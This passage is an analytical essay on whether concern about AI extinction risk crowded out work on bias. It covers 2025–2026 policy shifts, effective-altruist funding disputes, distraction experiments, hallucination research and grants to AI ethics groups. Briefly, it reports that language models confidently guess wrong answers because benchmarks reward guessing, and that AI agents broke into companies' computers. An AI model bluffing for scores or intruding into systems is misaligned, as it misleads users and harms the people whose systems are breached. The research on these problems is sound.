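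### Who took bias off the agenda in 2025

Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. This ended the reporting rule for powerful models along with the unfinished work on civil rights. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Three days after the repeal, a new order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

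In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with the American AI Safety Institute. The instructions no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills the institute wanted, and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". NIST had also dropped a request for tools to label synthetic content. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July its AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The headline of *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) listed both ethics and safety among the things the plan had left behind.

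These officials, who were not effective altruists, thought much of the work on bias and misinformation was itself political bias or a cover for censorship. They did not say that extinction mattered more than discrimination. Cruz had made the same charge of bias and censorship in his letter to Matheny, where he attacked NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and accused RAND of helping the government to police speech. He cited a RAND paper on AI-generated disinformation as part of his evidence. Cruz thought Open Philanthropy's friends were using present-day harms to control what Americans could say, whereas Politico's critics thought they cared too little about those harms.

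However, Cruz's letter is unreliable about the donors. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it wasn't. It also lists Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, although by Anthropic's account he had stepped down the previous December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

The British case is less clear. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle connected the change with economic growth and said that the institute's work would stay the same. Fraud and child abuse are present-day harms, so he did not exclude such harms altogether. He did exclude bias, by ranking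 risks by seriousness. An effective altruist might have used the same reasoning, though nothing Kyle said suggests that he got it from one. The change came three weeks after Trump's new order, when Britain had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington about fairness in AI.

The security work survived better than the fairness work in both countries. The renamed American centre has completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones. A critic could say, perhaps with some truth, that AI safety researchers protected their own programmes by presenting them as national security and left the ethics researchers to fend for themselves. But governments have always found it easier to pay for defence against weapons than for audits of employers, and they would have done so without Open Philanthropy's help.

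### The opposite complaint

Many opponents of regulation think EA donors have far too much influence and have used it to frighten people into supporting needless rules. In April 2024, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* attacked NIST for choosing as its head of AI safety Paul Christiano, whom it called a leader of effective altruism.

In November 2025, the investor David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this charge, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, quoted Open Philanthropy's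 reply that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits.

The $1 billion figure is plausible, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to give about that much in 2026. Sacks called it propaganda money, but a lot of it paid for technical research that few voters will ever hear about. He claimed that it had changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China and 39% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. An Ipsos survey with those same two figures put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, which suggests that people in rich Western countries are wary of AI for reasons other than EA funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers these billionaires talk about.

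Sacks and his allies have a reasonable point about power. A few very rich people, whom no voter chose, paid for the training of congressional staff, for a think tank that helped to draft an executive order, and for much of the research that both used. Anyone who dislikes such influence when the cause is deregulation should dislike it here too. But the same objection applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the president on an industry in which his friends invest. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, he has endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who favour tougher rules.

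Events in 2026 weakened the argument that the rules are needless. In May, Anthropic's powerful Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing new models before release. Trump weakened the plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that it would let China catch up. In September, Trump called the fear of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", and Sacks told CBS News that it was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days after that interview appeared, a bipartisan group of House members asked their leaders to advance AI safeguards in response to recent "warning shots" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026).

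The administration's attacks on the movement became much louder that month. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a poll from around that time in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. By mid-October, campaign money had also shifted. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future, an election fund that began with more than $100 million from opponents of AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while funds that support AI safety were gaining ground.

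### Looking for a bill that lost its place

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make companies check whether their automated decisions harm people. It is the most obvious example of an American bill on algorithmic bias that concern about existential risk might have pushed aside. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but it never passed. The 2019 bill failed before Open Philanthropy had any fellows in Congress, and whatever stopped it then could also explain the later failures.

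In June 2024, House Republicans removed the section on civil rights and algorithms from a draft privacy law to win over conservatives in their own party. This is the kind of loss the critics describe, but it had a different cause, as did the documented removals of 2025. The Bletchley programme matches the charge most closely, because bias got one session out of four and the organisers said why, although the summit would probably not have happened without the focus on AI safety.

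In October 2026 the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It gave the job of setting up incident reporting to Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous. The subjects of the report are close to those of Biden's section 4, and bias is not among them. So a government can concentrate on catastrophic risks and ignore discrimination while treating effective altruists as enemies. Officials may have learned which risks to call serious from years of EA-funded research, and kept that view after losing respect for effective altruists. But AI agents had been breaking into companies' computers since July, and officials didn't need effective altruists to tell them about that.

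Public records can't show a bill that nobody drafted because a senator's only AI specialist was busy with biosecurity, or a conversation in which an adviser said that bias could wait. Safety advocates can also fail to help without displacing anything. Jeff Hauser, a critic from the left, argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) that people who truly fear a catastrophe should be willing to compromise on their preferred policies to prevent one.

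Horizon has placed fellows in at least 15 congressional offices, and Congress publishes every bill and its sponsors. A researcher could study the fellows' influence more directly by counting the bills on discrimination, fraud and privacy that each member sponsored before, during and after a fellowship, and comparing those counts with the counts for similar members who never had a fellow. A drop during the fellowship would support the critics. The sample is small, and members who ask for an AI fellow may already be changing their priorities, but the study would provide better evidence than the critics quoted in Politico or Sacks have offered so far.

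## Tests of whether existential risk distracts the public

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of existential risk lowers public concern about present-day harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the first experiments on it, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three studies with 10,800 participants in total, they showed news headlines to people in the United States and Britain and asked them to rate different dangers from AI.

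### Four groups and five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi compared four groups. Three read five headlines, each with a short introductory text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about problems it already causes, such as bias, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or politics wouldn't affect the answers.

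Hoes and Gilardi ran the studies in 2024 on members of the online panel Prolific: 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the data.

In Study 1, participants rated how likely it was that AI would cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi call this "capability". They then realised that the question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about the likelihood of each problem within ten years and its impact if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions.

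The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
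| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present-day harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present-day harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines clearly made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, without making them less inclined to believe that it could cause present-day harms. Belief in present-day harms rose in Study 1, and the smaller rises in Study 3 could be due to chance. Participants in Study 3 thought present-day harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

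They also thought that the two would have about the same impact, which is surprising because one of them is the end of humanity. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 American voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but considerably more damaging. The difference from the earlier result suggests that ratings of impact depend a lot on how researchers ask the question.

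### The result that didn't fit

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. After reading about human extinction, people may well see a biased hiring tool as a smaller problem. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but a difference of 0.001 is not a good reason to change one's mind.

Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. It surveyed a larger sample about impact and found a rise of 0.11. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29, so the result is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. If the two studies are about equally precise, their average is a fall of roughly 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2. There is therefore probably little effect, and perhaps none, on how serious people think present-day harms are.

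The same headlines in Study 2 also raised the perceived likelihood of present-day harms, though that increase could easily be due to chance. Suppose people would otherwise have rated a harm 7 for likelihood and 7 for impact, and that their worry depends on the product of the two. With the rise in likelihood and the fall in impact, the product would go from 49 to $7.36 \times 6.58 \approx 48.4$, so even if both changes were real, people might have worried about as much as they would have without the headlines.

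### What the experiments leave out

A rating scale lets participants give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and bias, but an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also included rankings, which force a choice, and asked some participants to sign a petition, but the main text of their article concentrates on the ratings.

The results are harder to interpret because the control group read nothing about AI. Perhaps any alarming story about AI makes people more worried about everything it does. If so, the rise in Study 1 would be little evidence of an effect specific to extinction. A comparison with headlines about, for example, an AI company's quarterly results would have helped.

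Participants also read the headlines once and answered immediately. Someone who reads about extinction every week for a year might respond differently. By February 2024 many participants had already been exposed to a year of such stories, so everyone, including the control group, could already have been somewhat distracted. The participants were also recruited through Prolific, so the results may not apply to the people who set budgets, edit newspapers or write laws.

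The title of the article is therefore stronger than its evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went much further and declared that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post does rightly point out that Hoes had announced the results with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom", so she had no obvious bias in favour of people who worry about extinction.

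### Later surveys

More recent surveys have mostly asked related questions rather than testing distraction directly. On 11 March 2026, researchers questioned 89 people before and after a book talk at Harvard about the risk of extinction from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers only existential risk, so it doesn't show whether the audience became less worried about bias. Two or three more questions about present-day harms would have made it a small test of distraction, though the audience had chosen to attend and was not typical of the public.

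Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for getting people to act, while jobs and children were the strongest. If warnings of extinction are so ineffective at motivating people, they are less likely to be drawing many of them away from other campaigns. The finding also gives safety campaigners a practical reason to talk about present-day harms.

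RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers in a University College London survey named existential risk as their main worry, and that it didn't make the top ten. AI researchers have probably heard more about extinction than almost anyone, so if hearing about it displaced other worries, they should be among the first to show it. The survey can't rule out that their other worries would have been stronger if they hadn't heard about extinction.

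Even on LessWrong, where people have discussed AI takeover for years, the conversation moved towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. *From paperclips to bombs* found that most authors wrote about the full range of risks, so the shift didn't come from authors splitting into rival camps. However, a shift towards tangible risks doesn't necessarily mean more interest in harms such as discrimination by hiring software.

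### Searches and followers after spring 2023

No experiment can recreate spring 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement reached millions of people within ten weeks. Late that year, an AI governance analyst used Google search data to look for signs that existential risk was distracting the public from present-day harms. The analyst wrote for effective altruists and disclosed being closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp.

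To account for the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT, the analyst used a causal model in which general interest in AI affects searches about both existential risk and another topic, such as algorithmic bias. Interest in existential risk may also raise or lower searches about the other topic, and the model estimates this effect by holding general interest constant. The estimate is right only if nothing else drives both kinds of search.

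The analyst applied the model to 14 topics, including present-day harms, people who study them and their organisations. These are the five most informative estimates, in standard deviations:

| Search topic | Effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
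| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

An effect of 0.3 is fairly weak. It would raise a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile. The other nine estimates lay between −0.1 and 0.2, and all of them could be zero.

The analyst named copyright as a possible exception to the finding of no distraction, but considered it weak evidence because so many searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI. The estimate for "AI ethics" deserved the same attention because, although it is small, its interval excludes zero, and the phrase names the critics' own field. Searches for both topics still rose overall after spring 2023, by 1.0 standard deviation for AI ethics and 1.3 for copyright, so if talk of extinction held them back, it only slowed their growth.

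The largest positive estimate is for Bender, one of the best-known critics of talk about extinction risk. It exceeds the estimates for all five safety advocates the analyst used to check the model, including Stuart Russell at 0.3. A likely explanation is that journalists writing about extinction risk wanted to include someone who disagreed. That brought Bender an audience, but people who looked her up to read about extinction may not have learned anything about biased software.

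Critics also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during and after that spring as before it. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump around that time. But, as with searches, they might have gained even more if the news had been about their own research.

The analyst acknowledged that the causal model was inaccurate and that other causes had probably affected the results. For example, a televised hearing about both extinction and algorithmic bias would increase searches for both, and the model would wrongly show searches for one increasing searches for the other. The analyst considered each piece of evidence, including some on grants and government policy, weak by itself, but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim.

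The analyst suggested that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That may be true, but people are not close to agreeing, and foundations and governments still have to divide their budgets. They need to know whether attention to one problem takes away from the other.

### The argument, step by step

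Swoboda and colleagues used the search analysis as evidence in their own assessment of the distraction argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public debate towards future risks.
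- Politicians concentrate on laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

A further premise says that these effects distract from present-day harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt all four. Executives dominated policy discussions in other industries long before anyone feared AI, and tobacco and energy companies gained that influence by playing risks down. AI companies still react to present-day failures that embarrass them. In 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

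Some of their evidence is less convincing. They cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, and infer that the company would rather suppress discussion of all harms than use extinction as a distraction. But a company could stop employees from reporting risks and still use talk of extinction to distract the public.

Their reconstruction also leaves out the simplest version of the argument, that attention and officials' time are scarce. They do say that attention is not always zero-sum and that existential risk can draw people's attention to other dangers, which is true of some people some of the time. They also admit that priorities can conflict. Someone worried about bias may want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think cleaner data would do nothing to prevent it.

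A focus on extinction by AI could also distract the public from problems outside AI. Noema's essay warned that making it a priority would take attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The search analysis didn't cover this. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other social issues, but the main text of their article doesn't discuss the answers.

### The visibility gap

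Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), a group of twelve researchers mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, think concern about existential risk has already distracted governments. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, they describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and the speculative risks that officials discuss. They say the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, an international effort to agree on rules for AI, drew attention away from urgent social problems by giving too much weight to catastrophe.

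A review of 167 academic papers sorted the harms they described into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a lot of harm by 2023.

The study is much weaker evidence of a gap between what researchers found and what officials discussed, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues didn't apply their 14 categories to the government documents from both processes. They may be right about Bletchley, where bias took up part of one of the four roundtables. But even a measured gap wouldn't show that attention to extinction risk had caused it, since officials may ignore academic research on discrimination for many other reasons.

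They also say that mainstream English-language news coverage amplified the story of AI catastrophe throughout 2023. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to classify 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, all of which reported negative effects of AI. About 7% mentioned existential risks, while 13% covered discrimination and bias, about 14% privacy, and 25% economic risks such as job losses.

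These figures make it hard to argue that extinction risk pushed everything else out of the news, but they are rough. A front-page story counts the same as a passing mention. GPT-4o put about 15% of the summaries in a test sample into clearly wrong categories, and articles behind paywalls are missing. The study combines 34 months of coverage, from January 2022 to October 2024, so a few weeks dominated by extinction risk in spring 2023 might barely affect the average.

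The same three researchers found that newspapers mean different things by bias. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered six countries and compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 36% of the articles about AI's harms in right-wing outlets and 25% of those in left-wing ones. But the right-wing stories included complaints that Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were unfair to conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a face recognition error, and about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. So some coverage of "bias" has little to do with the problems AI ethics researchers mostly study.

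*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American daily newspapers, also found that their coverage emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. This contradicts *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which says that speculative risks dominate discussion while observable ones are neglected. That paper's examples include a 2025 work by Yudkowsky and Soares about superhuman AI killing everyone. Extinction dominates discussion of that work, but most people get their news elsewhere.

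In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) contrast the visibility gap with the Zurich experiments and call the question contested. They leave open whether talk of extinction affects the public agenda, funding or regulators' attention. This reading is fair because the two works study different things. Citizens can stay worried about bias while their representatives focus on other issues.

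### An experiment with institutions

Researchers could test institutions directly with an experiment on local governments. The United States has tens of thousands of them, and they buy software that affects residents and generally publish their agendas and budgets. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, so researchers already have some idea of how to reach officials and what they think.

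The researchers would randomly divide the local governments into three groups. The first would get a briefing on existential risk and the offer of a call with an expert. The second would get a general introduction to AI of the same length and a similar offer. The third would get nothing. Over the next year, the researchers would use public records to count the agenda items, staff time and spending devoted to addressing present-day AI harms, for example by auditing the software that screens job applicants.

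If officials briefed on existential risk did less about present-day harms than officials given a general introduction to AI, that would be evidence of crowding out. A comparison with officials who received no briefing would show whether hearing about AI at all makes officials do more. The researchers should also record what happened to other business, such as parks and parking, in case it lost time to AI.

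The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of local governments would normally discuss a present-day AI harm within a year, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of evidence, each group needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

local governments, or 3,750 in all. Briefings are cheap, so this is feasible. The researchers should publish their plan in advance and take money from neither camp.

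Researchers could test for distraction in newspapers by comparing extinction warnings that came out on quiet days, and got a lot of coverage, with warnings that came out just as a war started or a government fell. If coverage of extinction displaces other stories about AI, the warnings that got more coverage should be followed by fewer articles on bias. Researchers would have to look at the following weeks, because a war also pushes bias out of the news for a few days. Editors' lists of the stories they considered and dropped would be even better evidence, if newspapers were willing to share them.

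National governments are harder to study because there are few of them. A town council may also treat extinction as someone else's responsibility, which a ministry can't do. Large foundations are few too, and they rarely publish the proposals they reject.

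## Who pays for work on hallucination and bias

AI companies can lose customers when their products give false answers, so they have a reason to pay for research on hallucination. Discrimination by AI more often harms people who aren't customers, such as job applicants rejected by software that an employer bought, so companies have less reason to fund work on it. The best-known independent groups doing this work rely on foundations such as Ford and MacArthur.

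### Why chatbots guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, had support from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency.

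A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's and has to have seen the date, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text sets a rough minimum for the rate of false answers. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

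Their more general result compares answering questions with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones in an even mix:

$$\text{rate of false answers} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate on the true-or-false task}$$

A model with no information about a subject can only guess at random on the true-or-false task, so it is wrong half the time. The formula then gives a rate of false answers near 100%, which makes sense for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The result assumes that wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know" without stating anything false.

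Companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues think the problem persists because of how the industry grades the results. They looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give some. When a test gives no such credit, a model that is unsure can expect a better score if it guesses, like a student who gets nothing for a blank answer.

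### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues would add an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than, say, 75% confident. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a confidence threshold $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of two for this threshold, but their formula gives three.)

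In an example with invented numbers, two models take a 100-question test. Both answer 60 correctly, and on the other 40 their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model always guesses, so it can expect 10 more right answers and 30 wrong ones. The other responds "I don't know" to those 40.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
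| None | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that gives 30 false answers scores higher than the one that gives none. With a threshold of 20%, the guessing model still scores higher, as it should, because a 25% chance of being right is above the threshold. At 50% and above, the model that gives no false answers scores higher.

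This weakens the idea that companies will fix hallucination because their customers want them to. Buyers compare models by their test scores, and a company that trained its model to admit ignorance would lose ten points to its rival on the usual scoring. Users may also reward bluffing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is mostly about tests, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

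Kalai and colleagues don't think more specialised tests of hallucination will help much, because the popular tests would still reward guessing. They want to change the popular tests so that they discourage guessing, as some school exams already do and the American SAT used to. Changing the tests would probably cost far less than training a model, but no company gains much by going first, so this would be a sensible project for a charitable funder.

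### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), one of the best-known tests of false output, gave credit for "I don't know." It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote them to catch "imitative falsehoods," which a model generates because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 generated the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror," while the largest generated the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

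The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who could use the internet. Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues concluded that training models to do something other than imitate text from the web was a more promising way to make them truthful than making them bigger.

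TruthfulQA counted "no comment" as truthful, so a model that said nothing else would have scored 100% for truthfulness. The paper therefore also measured how often an answer was both true and informative. The best model scored 21% on this measure, and the human participant scored 87%.

Those scores are outdated, since they come from GPT-3 and its contemporaries, but language models still make things up, most often about rare subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so any confident description of one must be false. Models respond to these concepts much as they do to real but rare ones. That helps explain the trouble in courts, where a lawyer may ask about a case that few people have written about. The same weakness is a risk in medicine, where people rely on a model because they lack the knowledge to check it.

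It is unclear whether effective altruists funded TruthfulQA. In its acknowledgements, TruthfulQA thanks OpenAI for access to its models and names no grant funder. One author worked at OpenAI and the other two at Oxford, and the acknowledgements do not show who paid the Oxford researchers. Lin and colleagues also thank Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, for their help. This shows that people in the AI safety community shared an interest in false output, which continues in LawZero's work on honest AI, but it is not evidence of funding.

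### The Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR

An employer who buys a hiring tool will notice if it crashes, but may never notice that it rejects too many applicants from one group. The applicants will find it even harder to notice, since each sees only their own rejection. They also can't switch to another tool, because the employer chose this one. The threat of a lawsuit gives the employer some reason to care, but someone has to discover the discrimination before anyone can sue over it.

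Timnit Gebru's DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, both do this sort of work. The table shows their largest grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, according to the foundations' own records, including Ford's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* and *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, and MacArthur's *Code for Science and Society*. The last column divides each grant evenly over its period.

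| Recipient | Funder | Period | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | May 2019 to April 2020 | $212,000 | $212,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | May 2020 to April 2021 | $121,330 | $121,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | April 2021 to March 2026 | $570,000 | $114,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | July 2023 to June 2026 | $1,330,000 | $443,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2023, 12 months | $250,000 | $250,000 |
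| | Ford Foundation | September 2025 to August 2027 | $710,144 | $355,000 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | October 2021 to March 2024 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2021, 24 months | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | October 2023 to September 2025 | $1,100,000 | $550,000 |
| | MacArthur Foundation | 2023, 11 months | $450,000 | $491,000 |
| | Ford Foundation | January 2025 to September 2026 | $1,250,000 | $714,000 |
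| | MacArthur Foundation | 2025, 22 months | $800,000 | $436,000 |

Several other foundations have also given money. The Heising-Simons Foundation gave the League $400,000 in 2023, and the Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) included nearly $200,000 for DAIR. The MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* lists two small early grants to the League, one for its team to attend the premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about its work. Including $500,000 that DAIR received in 2026, all these grants come to about $10 million since 2019, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone could be worth 16 times as much.

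The two groups have raised more than the $10 million. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* also lists the Kapor Center and Open Society among the institute's first funders. The League's funding is hard to trace because four organisations have received grants on its behalf.

Ford's support for the two groups grew during the years when people worried most that AI safety was distracting from present-day harms. If each grant is spread evenly over its term, Ford's total rose from about $0.5 million in 2022 to $1.2 million in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is high partly because old and new grants overlapped.

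There are signs that funding has tightened since then. Unless Ford has added another grant, the League has had about $355,000 a year from it since July 2026, more than a third less than in 2024. Ford's last grant to DAIR in the table ran out in September. MacArthur's grants to DAIR are also slightly smaller per year than before. Nothing in the records links these changes to existential risk, and two recipients are too few to show what Ford is doing across the field.

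Ford could afford to give much more. Its endowment was $16 billion in 2023, and the 5% minimum payout on that would be $800 million a year. Its 2025 support for the League and DAIR was about 0.2% of that payout. If small grants amount to neglect, Ford has also neglected algorithmic bias, and it can't justify this by a belief that AI might kill everyone.

Gebru worried about antagonising potential funders, which could lose a group money even if nobody were concerned about extinction. When she launched DAIR in 2021 with $3.7 million, she wrote that the tech leaders who pushed out people like her also "control big philanthropy", according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). DAIR therefore planned to earn some of its own income from consulting.

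### The wider field

Work on present-day harms has many other small and medium-sized funders. In 2025 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the ACLU Foundation, a civil liberties group, $500,000 to analyse policy and test whether online systems discriminate. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, lists more than 30 backers, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Open Society. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute aren't on the list.

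Some EA money does reach this field. Tallinn has given to Angelina Wang's laboratory and to FAccT. The *Funder List* of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but the original donor is unknown, as with LawZero.

Data & Society also lists the National Science Foundation as a funder for 2024 to 2026. Public money matters here because many of the people who study discrimination work at universities, but a government can withdraw it for its own reasons. In 2025 the Trump administration removed fairness from the skills NIST wanted in outside researchers, which is a clearer threat to this kind of work than anything effective altruists have done.

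### The $200 million and the $500 million

Two groups of foundations have announced sums much larger than any of these grants. In November 2023, on the day Vice President Harris spoke in London about AI's present harms, ten foundations promised to support the same goals. In the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, they described themselves as "collectively contributing" more than $200 million.

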